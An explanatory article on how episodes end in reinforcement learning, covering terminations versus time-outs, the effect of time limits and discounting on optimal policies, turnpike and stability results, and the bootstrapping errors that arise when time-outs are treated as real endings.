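# Episode endings, time limits and what a trained policy does when it keeps running

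## What is an episode, and how can it end?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error what to do in each situation, guided by a numerical signal called reward. Training usually consists of episodes. In each episode, the program starts from some initial position and acts until the episode ends, and then the software restores an initial position for the next one. Some tasks, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, end on their own. Walking across an open plain does not, so the people training a robot to do it have to choose an ending. In both cases, the training data stop where the episodes stop, but the trained program can keep running past that point.

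### Agent, environment and return

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes even a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. At each time step, the agent receives the current state s and picks an action a. One step later, the environment returns a reward r and a new state s'.

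A Markov decision process is the formal model of this exchange. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s', r | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in s' with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

A common test case is Walker2D, a simulated robot with a torso and two legs. According to the documentation page *Walker2D* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulation, the agent observes 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles and the speeds of all these) and outputs six torques for the leg hinges. Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

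A policy is the rule that picks the action. Formally it is a function π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state, and in current practice it is usually a neural network. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and that number is the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the unlimited return from step t as

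G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward. With γ below 1 the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. For a task that stops at a fixed step T, they count only the rewards up to T:

G(t, T) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)

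The value of a state, v(s), is the return one can expect from s onward if the policy picks every action.

The choice between the two returns matters more as the limit gets closer. With a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the limited return at the start of the episode is 99.996 and the unlimited return is 100. The limited return falls to 63.4 at step 900 and 9.6 at step 990, while the unlimited return stays at 100. The difference is the tail of rewards beyond the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the tail that begins n steps ahead by r_max γ^n / (1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward, and uses the bound to decide how many extra steps to simulate past the nominal limit. In this example, 459 extra steps bring the tail below 1.

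### Termination and time-out

The formula for G(t) sums rewards forever, but an episode ends. The usual solution is to treat the ending as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so the same formula covers episodes that end and those that don't. The value of the absorbing state must satisfy v = 0 + γv, and for γ below 1 the only solution is v = 0. The absorbing state determines how much reward the learning rule counts after the end, but doesn't describe where the robot's body would have gone next.

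The convention fits some endings much better than others. Walker2D ends an episode when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, or when the torso tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). By then, the robot has fallen or is about to. This is a termination, an ending caused by the state reached. If the robot is still walking at step 1,000, eight simulated seconds into the run, the software stops the episode anyway, although state 1,000 looks much like state 999. This is a time-out, an ending caused only by a step limit.

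Programmers often call a time-out a "truncation", the term used in Gymnasium, the software library that includes Walker2D. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that no further reward is available after a termination, so the value beyond it is 0. After a truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, so the learning rule uses an estimate of the final state's value. With a steady reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 0 after a termination and 100 after a truncation, so a rule that confuses the two learns from wrong numbers. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported both endings through a single "done" signal, which version 0.26 replaced with separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*). Current training code keeps the two endings apart. For example, *rl-triton* (2026),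 a set of routines for running these calculations on graphics processors, uses a successor value of zero after a termination and a supplied continuation value after a truncation.

The task's designer decides which endings count as terminations. Walker2D, for example, has a setting that turns off the fall condition, so the simulation continues with the robot on the floor. A step limit can also be part of the task. The Farama Foundation classes such a limit as a termination and says the state should include the remaining time. Towers and colleagues count any state-dependent reason to stop as a termination, but the Farama Foundation's post counts a robot that steps out of bounds as truncated, because it considers the boundary a physical restriction and not part of the task.

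### Why trainers use time limits

Time limits are arbitrary but useful in training. The Farama Foundation notes that an agent might otherwise go on "wandering in circles forever". Without a limit, a Walker2D policy that stood still would collect one point per step indefinitely and fill the training data with examples of standing still. Time limits also make it easier to collect data in batches. Pardo and colleagues emphasize that frequent restarts from diverse states keep learning from settling on a policy that only works in a small part of the state space. In one of their tasks, the agent pushes a cube to a target, which then jumps elsewhere, so the task never ends on its own. They found it necessary to cut training episodes at 50 steps, enough in most cases to reach one target.

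Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured how much resets help. They trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each pairing of algorithm and task. They then repeated the training with random resets, at a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. Like a time-out, such a reset does not depend on the robot's state. In Swimmer, where a snake-like robot has to move forward, resets raised the final reward rate of three of the algorithms by 370, 465 and 1,384 percent. In Pusher, an object-pushing task that the algorithms had already learned reasonably well, the change was between −1.2 and 2.0 percent. The comparison is between the best of three reset rates and a single condition without resets, which somewhat overstates the benefit of resets,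 though hardly by enough to explain the Swimmer figures.

Wan and colleagues trace the benefit to two causes. One is that resets free the learner from dead ends. In HumanoidStandup, a task in which a robot has to get up from the ground, one algorithm spent a long stretch of training in a small set of low-reward poses. The robot could physically leave them, but the algorithm did not explore enough to find out how, and a reset moved it out. Hopper, a one-legged robot, physically cannot stand up once it has fallen, so without resets a single fall could spoil the rest of training.

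The other cause is drift in the network's inputs. Without resets, the angle of the Swimmer's front segment moved from 0 to about −50 radians, roughly eight full turns, within the first million steps. Full turns leave the segment in the same orientation, but the network receives a number it has not received before. Wan and colleagues wrapped the angles into a single turn without changing the physics. The three algorithms that had gained most from resets then improved by 347 to 1,608 percent with no resets.

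### Running past the end

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, nothing outside the system makes any choices. The state determines the probabilities of the actions, and state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Summing over the actions gives one transition rule:

P(s' | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) p(s' | s, a)

Mathematicians call such a system a Markov chain. Engineers call it a closed loop, and they call the agent a controller and the environment a plant. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, each state has exactly one successor, so the starting state determines the whole run.

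This rule doesn't cover the last state of an episode, because no state follows it. There are three ways to handle that state, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a mark on the floor, and it acts ten times a second. When it enters a circle with a radius of half a metre around the mark, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode terminates. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so training favours speed. Say the robot enters the circle at step 40, heading for the centre at one metre per second.

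In a stopped run, the state at step 40 repeats indefinitely. The robot stays half a metre from the mark and does not move, although its recorded speed is one metre per second. This is the absorbing-state convention taken literally, and it implies that the robot has arrived permanently.

In a reset loop, the robot is back at a starting position at step 41 and sets off again. It is inside the circle for about one step in forty. Wan and colleagues built such loops by removing the time limit from Walker2D and four similar tasks while keeping the restart after a fall or a flip. They treated each restart as part of the run and gave it a penalty of 10. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, with the restarts included, every policy has exactly one stationary distribution, meaning a distribution over states that a further step of the loop leaves unchanged. The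 run may not converge to it. If every trip takes exactly 40 steps, the robot's position keeps cycling with period 40, but two possible trip lengths with no common divisor above 1, such as 40 and 41, are enough for convergence. This regularity comes from the restarts, so it doesn't show what the robot would do without them.

A continued run does not reset the environment. At step 41 the robot is ten centimetres further on and the policy outputs another action. If the speed does not change, the robot passes over the mark and leaves the circle on the far side about ten steps after it came in. If the policy happens to brake, the robot may stay. Training favoured neither outcome, because every episode had ended by then.

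The Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* is one such simulation, in which a ball driven by forces has to come within 0.5 metres of a target. One setting determines whether the episode ends there or continues. If it continues, another setting determines whether the target stays where it is or moves to a new place. Only a continuing run with a fixed target tests whether the ball remains at the goal, because a new target gives the policy another trip like those it trained on.

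A policy keeps acting in a continued run, because a neural network returns an action for any observation and cannot declare itself finished unless the designer has included an action for stopping. After a time-out, there is some reason to expect similar behavior to continue. A robot that walked through steps 900 to 1,000 will probably be in a familiar state at step 1,001, although a quantity that drifts, like the Swimmer's angle, can carry it away from the states it met in training. After a termination, the behavior is harder to predict. If no episode started inside the circle around the mark, the policy never acted there in training, and its behavior depends on how the network generalises from outside. The ending may also have hidden a harmful consequence of the policy's behavior. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car trained to complete a set number of laps, which is not penalised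 for a line that leads to a crash just past the finish because the episode ends first, but in a continued run the car would crash. Whether a policy rests at its goal, leaves it, circles back or breaks down depends on how the closed loop behaves in states where training may have supplied no data. So does whether the loop has an attractor, a set of states that it stays in once there and returns to from all nearby states.

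## How does a time limit change the best behavior?

Even an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always picks the action with the highest expected return behaves differently depending on when the episode ends. Rewards and penalties after the ending don't count, so close to a time limit, an action with an immediate gain and a delayed penalty becomes attractive, and a long trip to a place with higher rewards stops being worthwhile.

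### Working backwards from the limit

The standard way to find the best policy for a fixed number of steps is backward induction, which starts at the end. Let W(s, k) be the highest expected return from state s with k steps left. With no steps left the agent can earn nothing more, so W(s, 0) = 0, unless the task pays a final reward. Each further step then follows from the one before:

W(s, k+1) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) W(s', k) ]

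Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. The calculation gives a best action for every pair of s and k, and the best action in the same state can change with k. Pardo and colleagues describe the time-limited task as a stack of copies of one environment, one per time step. Every action leads to the next copy, except in the last copy, where it ends the episode. A policy that observes only s gets the same input for that state in every copy, so in general the best policy needs the remaining time as an input. Leaving it out also distorts what the policy learns.

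The smallest example in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and each step there gives a reward of −1. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0. With two steps left, jumping immediately earns 1 and then loses it, for a total of 0, while staying for one step and then jumping earns 1. Waiting is better at every earlier step for the same reason. The best policy therefore stays for T−1 steps and jumps on the last one, earning a total of 1 whatever the time limit T.

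An agent that doesn't receive the remaining time as an input does best by staying in A forever, at least when the limit is three steps or more. (With a limit of two, it can earn 0.25 on average by jumping with probability one half at each step.) If the run continues past the limit, this agent is still safe in A, while the optimal time-aware agent is in the trap, losing 1 at every step.

The Queue of Cars is a less extreme example. The agent is stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. When the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for queuing. With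 two steps left, it is better to queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first.

The gap between queuing and overtaking widens over the whole road. With unlimited time, an agent that always queues is certain to reach the exit, while one that always overtakes gets there only about 35 percent of the time. With exactly nine steps for nine slots, always overtaking succeeds 13 percent of the time and always queuing 0.2 percent. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the remaining time was an input, PPO learned to switch optimally between the two actions as time ran down. Without that input, it learned worse mixtures of the two, which varied with the random seed.

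Pardo and colleagues found a similar effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps. With the time-aware policy, the robot hops normally until just before the limit, then throws itself forward in what they call a "photo finish". The leap gains distance, and although the robot would fall and end the episode if the simulation continued, it would lose only rewards that the limit had already cut off. The policy is still the right one for a 300-step task, but training a robot to hop indefinitely would require a different objective.

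A time-aware policy has no defined behavior past its time limit, because it never encountered those clock values in training. One option is to fix its clock so that N steps always remain. Control engineers call this a receding horizon. At every step, the agent plans N steps ahead but carries out only the first action. In the Last Moment problem, with N of 2 or more, such an agent never jumps, because jumping one step later is always at least as good. It therefore misses the reward of 1 but avoids the trap.

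### Two places to rest

The horizon can also determine where an agent settles. Suppose staying in the current place, call it home, pays 0.2 per step. Twenty steps away, along a road that pays nothing, is a place that pays 1 per step. With n steps left and no discounting, staying earns 0.2n and moving earns n − 20. Moving is better if

n − 20 > 0.2n, that is, if n > 25

With a limit of 100 steps, the agent should leave home at once, which earns 80 instead of the 20 it would get by staying. With a limit of 25, leaving and staying both earn 5. With a limit of 24, the agent should stay, and an observer who watched only 24-step episodes would conclude that it prefers home.

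The time left also matters while the agent is travelling. An agent that is 15 steps from the better place and 5 steps from home should turn back if it has 17 steps left, because going forward earns 2 and going home earns 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. With 18 steps left, it should keep going, because going forward earns 3 and going home earns 2.6.

If we remove the limit and discount the rewards instead, staying at home forever is worth 0.2/(1−γ). Moving is worth γ^20/(1−γ), because the payments start 20 steps later. The agent should move if γ^20 > 0.2, which means γ above about 0.923. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 2 and moving about 1.2, so the agent should stay. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 20 and moving about 82, so it should move.

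With γ = 0.9, the closed loop has two attractors, the better place and home. An agent that starts at either one stays there. Between them, an agent within 17 steps of the better place goes to it, and one 18 or 19 steps away goes home. With γ = 0.99, every starting point leads to the better place, so it is the only attractor.

### Discounting as a chance of ending

A discount factor has much the same effect as a time limit because it can be read as one. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but the run ends after every step with probability 1−γ. The run lasts long enough to reach a reward k steps ahead with probability γ^k, so that reward adds γ^k times its size to the expected total. The expected total is therefore exactly the discounted sum. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, calls this reading well known and describes it as a random time horizon with a geometric distribution.

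Such a run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The chance that it lasts the 20 unrewarded steps to the better place is 12 percent for γ = 0.9 and 82 percent for γ = 0.99. In the Queue of Cars without a limit, overtaking is best at every slot if γ is below 6/7, meaning the run has more than a one in seven chance of ending at each step.

With this kind of ending, an agent that has survived 1,000 steps has the same chance of surviving the next one as an agent that has just started, so the best action depends only on the state. With other random endings, that chance changes over time. Suppose that 90 percent of runs last 10 steps and the rest last 1,000, and that the agent starts at home. Setting off at once earns 980 in a long run and nothing in a short one, or 98 on average. Waiting 10 steps and then setting off earns 972 in a long run and 2 in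 a short one, or 99 on average. The best policy is therefore to wait until the agent can tell which kind of run it is in, which means the agent needs to observe elapsed time. *Markov decision processes with random horizon* (1996) covers the general case, in which an optimal stationary policy, one that ignores time, may not exist. Backward induction still works if the ending time has an upper bound. Otherwise there is no last step to start from, and the paper's method is to solve a long but finite problem, carry out the first decision and repeat.

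The two kinds of ending fit into one formula if the discount factor can vary. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a fixed limit as a discount factor that drops to zero at the last step. Before that step, the factor can take any non-negative value that keeps the returns within numerical limits. Learning still worked in experiments with some factors above 1, though the value estimates became noisier.

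### Turnpikes

The best action depends on the time remaining when the limit is near, but usually not when it is far away. In *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (1968), Shapiro proved that with finite numbers of states and actions, the best first decision for a long enough horizon is also a best decision for an infinite horizon. A turnpike is an American toll road. On a long trip, it makes sense to drive to the turnpike and stay on it until near the destination, but on a short trip the detour isn't worth it.

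Piunovskiy gives a short proof for the discounted case. As k grows, W(s, k) approaches the value of the unlimited problem in every state. Let Δ be the smallest loss from taking a wrong action in the unlimited problem and acting optimally afterwards. Replacing the unlimited values with W(s, k) changes the estimated worth of each action by less than some error ε. Once ε is below Δ/2, the errors can't make a wrong action look better than a right one, so from that k on, every optimal action in the limited problem is also optimal in the unlimited one. The smallest such k is the turnpike integer, K*. In a task of T steps, the policy needs to know the remaining time only for the last K* decisions. If two actions tie in the unlimited problem, though, the best first action can keep alternating between them as the horizon grows.

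The proof works for any final reward, so the final reward can change only the last K* decisions. If the final reward for each state equals that state's unlimited value, then W(s, k) also equals that value for every k, and the time limit never changes the best action.

K* can be very large. In the example with two resting places, an agent at home with γ = 0.99 should set off if at least 26 steps remain, almost the same as without discounting. With γ = 0.93 at least 44 steps must remain, and with γ = 0.923 at least 80. As γ falls towards the critical value (0.9227 to four digits), this number grows without bound, because staying and moving become almost equally good and even a small loss at the end can change which is better. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that nearly every finite problem has such critical discount factors and characterises them completely.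 An engineer who chooses γ close to one of them cannot rely on a fixed planning horizon.

Without discounting, the values W(s, k) usually grow without bound as k increases, so the proof needs a different condition. Piunovskiy requires the gain in value from one extra step to become equal across all states as k grows. Then the early decisions in a long task must be among those with the highest long-run average reward. The two-place example meets the condition, because with enough time left every starting point gains exactly 1 from an extra step. In some other problems the gains never become equal, and the turnpike property can fail.

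Control theorists usually state the result in terms of where the system spends its time. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, trace early observations of the effect to von Neumann in 1938 and the term to a 1958 book by Dorfman and co-authors. Under their definition, for any small distance ε around a steady state, there is a fixed bound on the number of steps the optimal run spends farther away than ε, and that bound holds for every horizon and starting state. If the bound is 30 steps, a run of 100 steps spends at least 70 within ε of the steady state, and a run of 10,000 spends at least 9,970 there.

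Their numerical example is a system whose state x doubles at every step unless a control w counteracts it, so the next state is 2x + w. Each step adds a penalty of (x−2)² + w², the run starts at x = 0, and the horizons range from 5 to 40 steps. The steady state with the lowest penalty is x = 1, held by w = −1. All the optimal runs go there, stay for the middle of the run and leave near the end, which control theorists call a leaving arc. From x = 1 with two steps left, the best control is zero for both steps, because the state rises to 2, where there is no penalty, and then to 4, which no longer counts. If the run continued with the control still at zero, x would go on to 8, 16 and 32. The Hopper's leap is the same phenomenon in a robot.

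*Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, a 2025 survey by Trélat and Zuazua Iriondo, describes the turnpike property as holding for a wide class of long-horizon problems. But according to *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026), the steady state that a run approaches can depend on where the run starts, and sometimes no steady state attracts all optimal runs. The two-place example with γ = 0.9 has a simple version of this dependence. Rigorous results for random systems, which are closer to most reinforcement-learning tasks, came late. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) credits Sun, Wang and Yong with the first, in the special case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It also reports extensions to mean field control, in which the average behavior of a population affects each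 member.

### Whether a discounted optimum settles at all

The turnpike theorem relates the best behavior in long tasks to the unlimited problem, but the best policy for a discounted unlimited problem may not settle anywhere. Control engineers study this question using a cost instead of a reward. The cost is zero at a desired rest point and positive elsewhere, and the policy minimises the total. Without discounting, staying away from the rest point would make the total infinite, so if a finite total is possible, the best policy must approach the rest point. With discounting, the total can stay finite even as the state moves further and further from the rest point.

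Discounting can make the best policy unstable even in a system whose state is a single number x. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, where u is the control, and the penalty at each step is x² + u². The standard solution for linear systems with quadratic penalties gives the best policy for each discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the policy shrinks x to 42 percent of its size at every step. With γ = 0.25, it lets x grow by 22 percent per step, because controlling x adds a penalty now, while the penalties for a larger x come later and are heavily discounted. The best policy changes from shrinking x to letting it grow when γ falls below 1/3.

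Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, give a simple condition that rules out such behavior. Let V(x) be the lowest achievable discounted cost from state x, and g the cost of the current step. By definition V(x) = g + γV(x'), where x' is the next state under the best policy. Rearranging shows that V falls from x to x' exactly when

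V(x) < g / (1−γ)

The right-hand side is the total cost if the current cost repeated forever. If the best plan's total cost is always lower than that by a fixed margin, V keeps falling and the state moves towards the rest point. A function that falls along every run in this way is called a Lyapunov function and is the usual tool for proving stability.

Gaitsgory and colleagues replace g with the lowest possible cost of a step in state x, so that the condition can be applied without knowing the best policy. In the one-number example, the condition then holds for γ above 3/4, although the policy is stable from 1/3 upwards. In their own example, which has two state variables, the condition holds from about 0.846 and the system is stable from about 0.312. A discount factor that does not meet the condition may therefore still give a stable system.

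*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) covers general nonlinear systems under two assumptions. The first, controllability, is that from any state the agent can approach the rest point at a total cost that stays bounded however close γ comes to 1. The second, detectability, is that the state cannot stay far from the rest point while the cost stays near zero. Under these assumptions, for any starting region and any small distance, every optimal run from that region will end up within that distance of the rest point if γ is close enough to 1. This does not guarantee that the run reaches the point exactly. The wheeled robot whose episodes end at the edge of its goal circle has no comparable guarantee about the centre.

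Gaitsgory and colleagues replace detectability with strict dissipativity, an assumption that also covers some tasks that reward output instead of penalising distance. They tested it on a simulated chemical reactor whose controller maximises the output of one substance. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, the reactor settled within about 0.001 of the best steady state. With γ = 0.9 and 0.8, it ended visibly farther away. Changing the discount factor can therefore gradually move the state where a system settles, as well as switch the system between two such states.

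Raising γ does not always make a system more stable, either. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a linear example in which the best policy is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above that. The system settles by itself, and with γ near zero the best policy barely touches it. At slightly larger values, the best policy intervenes for short-term gains and destabilises the system. An older test certified stability only for γ from 0.97 upwards, while their new one certifies it from 0.30. They also give an exact criterion for stability, and methods for finding a stable policy that performs almost as well as the unstable optimum.

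These thresholds apply per step, and simulated robots take very short steps, so the discount factor of 0.99 common in reinforcement learning may not be as far from them as it looks. In Walker2D, where each step lasts 0.008 seconds, 0.99 per step amounts to about 0.28 per second. Whether that is high enough depends on how quickly the robot can recover from a disturbance and how much reward it gives up to do so.

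Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, prove that under similar assumptions the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target, though it may leave in between. The adjustable parameter is again γ. For a receding horizon, *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* constructs a Lyapunov function under similar assumptions, so an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can settle too.

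Designers can also build stability into the reward. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the agent in proportion to the current value of a Lyapunov function chosen in advance, and adds a penalty whenever that value falls more slowly than a set rate. If the best value function is finite and continuous and a best policy exists, that policy brings the system to the rest point exponentially fast from nearby states, even with discounting. This result applies to the exact best policy, which training only approximates.

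## What goes wrong when a time-out is treated as a real ending?

The optimal policies described so far were calculated exactly. A training algorithm has to estimate the same values from sampled steps, and it most easily goes wrong at the last step of an episode, because the correct update there depends on why the episode ended. An algorithm that treats every time-out as a real ending learns that rewards stop at whatever state the agent had reached when time ran out.

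### The update at the last step

Most current algorithms keep an estimate v̂(s) of the value of each state, in a table for small problems and in a neural network called the critic for large ones. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm moves v̂(s) a little towards a target y. For a task with no natural time limit, Pardo and colleagues write the correct target as

y = r after a termination

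y = r + γ v̂(s') after any other step, including a time-out

Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. Time-limit bootstrapping, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping, means continuing to do this when an episode ends by time-out. The common mistake is to use y = r for time-outs as well as real endings.

A task with a single state shows how large the error can be. Every step pays 1 and leads back to the same state, so with γ = 0.99 the true value is 100. Suppose the software cuts the episode every 50 steps and the algorithm counts each cut as an ending. In 49 updates out of 50 the target is 1 + 0.99v, and in the remaining one it is 1. The estimate settles where it equals the average target:

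v = 1 + 0.99 × (49/50) × v, so v = 1 / (1 − 0.9702) ≈ 33.6

With a cut every 1,000 steps, the estimate is about 91. Treating the cut as an ending has the same effect as adding a one in 50, or one in 1,000, chance that the run ends at each step, on top of the discounting. If the reward is −1 per step instead of +1, the error has the opposite sign. With a cut every 50 steps, the estimate is then −33.6 instead of −100, so the state looks better than it is.

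An error that shrinks every value in the same proportion may leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Time-outs rarely affect values so evenly, and the error does the most damage when the agent reaches some states mainly late in episodes. Suppose an agent moves through a long corridor of numbered cells and gets a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each episode starts at cell 0 and lasts 50 steps, and the policy moves forward one cell per step. Every cell has a true value of 100. But the agent leaves cell 49 only on the last step of an episode, so the estimate for that cell settles at 1. Cell 30 gets 18.2 and cell 0 gets 39.5. From cell 30, turning back to cell 29 now looks better (19.8) than going on to cell 31 (18.2), although both are worth the same. In any task where progress takes time, the bias is largest in the states that are furthest along.

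Time-limit bootstrapping alone does not fix this example. Every episode stops when the agent reaches cell 50, so the agent never acts from there and a table keeps its initial value for that cell. If that value is zero, all the targets are as wrong as before. A neural network would extrapolate a value from the neighbouring cells. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions and recommend random starting states so that the agent experiences more of the state space.

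Evaluating a finished policy can go wrong in the same way. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) deals with recorded robot episodes that someone stopped by hand. It calls the assumption that the robot would never have reached its goal in them "truncation bias". Under this assumption, every state in a timed-out episode gets the worst possible value, and the policy looks weaker than it is. The paper proposes computing a first set of values from part of the data and using them to estimate what the interrupted episodes were worth.

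### Bootstrapping past a real ending

The opposite error is to add γ v̂(s') after a termination. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step until it falls. The correct target for the step on which it falls is 1. If the algorithm adds the value of the fallen state, the target depends on an estimate that no update corrects, because no episode continues from a fallen position. A table that starts at zero happens to give the right answer. A network extrapolates from the upright states just before the fall, which may have values near 100. The target for falling is then also near 100, so the learned values don't favor staying upright.

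The way programs store data can cause the same error. PPO implementations typically write the steps of consecutive episodes into one long array, and *rl-triton* warns that the value stored after an episode's last step belongs to the next episode. If a program uses that value when an episode ends in a fall, it treats the fall as a return to the starting position with no penalty.

Some endings are hard to classify. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes an existing policy while an expert watches and can trigger an emergency stop. It records the stop as a truncation and bootstraps from the next state, because a termination would cut off all later reward, and losing that reward would outweigh every other part of the objective. When stops counted as terminations, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, even with the added reward set to zero everywhere.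 It drifted away from the original policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed.

An ending can also be partial. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), breaking a safety constraint multiplies the bootstrapped value by a factor between 0 and 1, without resetting the simulator. The factor shrinks exponentially with the size of the violation. A factor of 1 gives an ordinary step, and a factor close to 0 is almost a termination. When the simulator ends an episode, the paper bootstraps after time limits but not after true terminal states, which it calls standard practice.

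### State aliasing

In a task with a natural time limit, a time-out is a real ending, and y = r is the right target for it. But a policy without a clock gets the same input for a state whether 2 steps remain or 200, a problem called state aliasing.

An algorithm that is given the number of remaining steps k can keep a separate estimate v̂(s, k) for each k, so its targets never conflict. Without k, the updates for one state sometimes include future value and sometimes don't, and the estimate settles on an average. Pardo and colleagues point out that this average depends on the agent's behavior. If an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends there on one step in T, but if it always leaves immediately, the episode never ends there. The targets therefore shift as the policy improves, although the environment has not changed.

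They built a small task, the Two-Goal Gridworld, to isolate the effect. Reaching the top-right cell pays 50 and reaching the bottom-left cell pays 20. Each move costs 1 and staying put is free. Episodes start in a random cell and end at a goal or after three steps. The training algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each cell, and it ran on random actions with γ = 0.99 until the estimates converged. Pardo and colleagues compared three versions, which learned three different policies:

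- The standard version has no clock and counts time-outs as endings. It always heads for the closest goal, even when the goal is too far away to reach in time.
- The time-aware version has a separate table for each time step. It heads for the closest goal if there is enough time, and otherwise stays put.
- The version with time-limit bootstrapping also has no clock, but treats the time-out as an interruption. It always heads for the goal that pays 50.

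The arithmetic behind the standard version's mistake is short. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. In a cell farther away, the agent has one, two or three steps left equally often, so two updates in three include the value of the next cell. The estimate therefore settles at

v(s) = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × v(s')

where s' is the best neighbouring cell. This gives 31.3 at two moves from the larger goal, 19.7 at three moves and 12.0 at four. But no episode is long enough for four moves, so the most that the agent can get from that last cell is 0, by staying put. Bootstrapping has passed the value of the goal from cell to cell into places from which the agent cannot reach it. Pardo and colleagues call this leakage.

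In this task, the agent should go to a goal if one is within three moves and stay put otherwise, which takes only one fixed action per cell. A policy without a clock could therefore have represented the best time-limited behavior, but the aliasing still damaged the learning.

The standard version is also wrong for a task without a time limit. In that task, a cell four moves from the larger goal is worth 44.6, and even an agent next to the smaller goal should head for the larger one if the larger one is up to 23 moves away. The standard version's estimates lose about a third of their value with every extra move, so the agent does not head for the larger goal from far enough away. These leaked values are too high for the three-step task and too low for the unlimited one.

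Monte Carlo methods, which learn from complete returns, avoid leakage. They update an estimate from the rewards an episode collected, and no three-step episode that starts four moves from a goal collects the 50. But they can't make up for a missing clock. In the Last Moment problem, they average the returns of jumps made at any step, which hides that only a jump on the last step is worth making. They also don't fix time-outs in unlimited tasks, because a complete return leaves out every reward after the cut. In the one-state task with a cut every 50 steps, the average complete return is 21.8, which is further from 100 than the bootstrapped estimate of 33.6.

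To see whether aliasing matters in larger tasks, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. They used ten random seeds and a limit of 1,000 steps in every task except Reacher, where it was 50. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed equally well at first, and then the standard version, without the time input, stalled, for example in Walker2D and Humanoid. Early in training, a policy falls long before step 1,000 and hardly ever reaches the time limit. As it improves, more of its episodes reach the limit and its targets conflict more often. With γ = 1, where the missing future reward is much larger, the standard version often diverged.

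In the InvertedPendulum task, the time-aware critic quickly learned that the expected return declines as time runs out, while the standard critic slowly learned to predict a single constant. In Hopper with γ = 1, the standard agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

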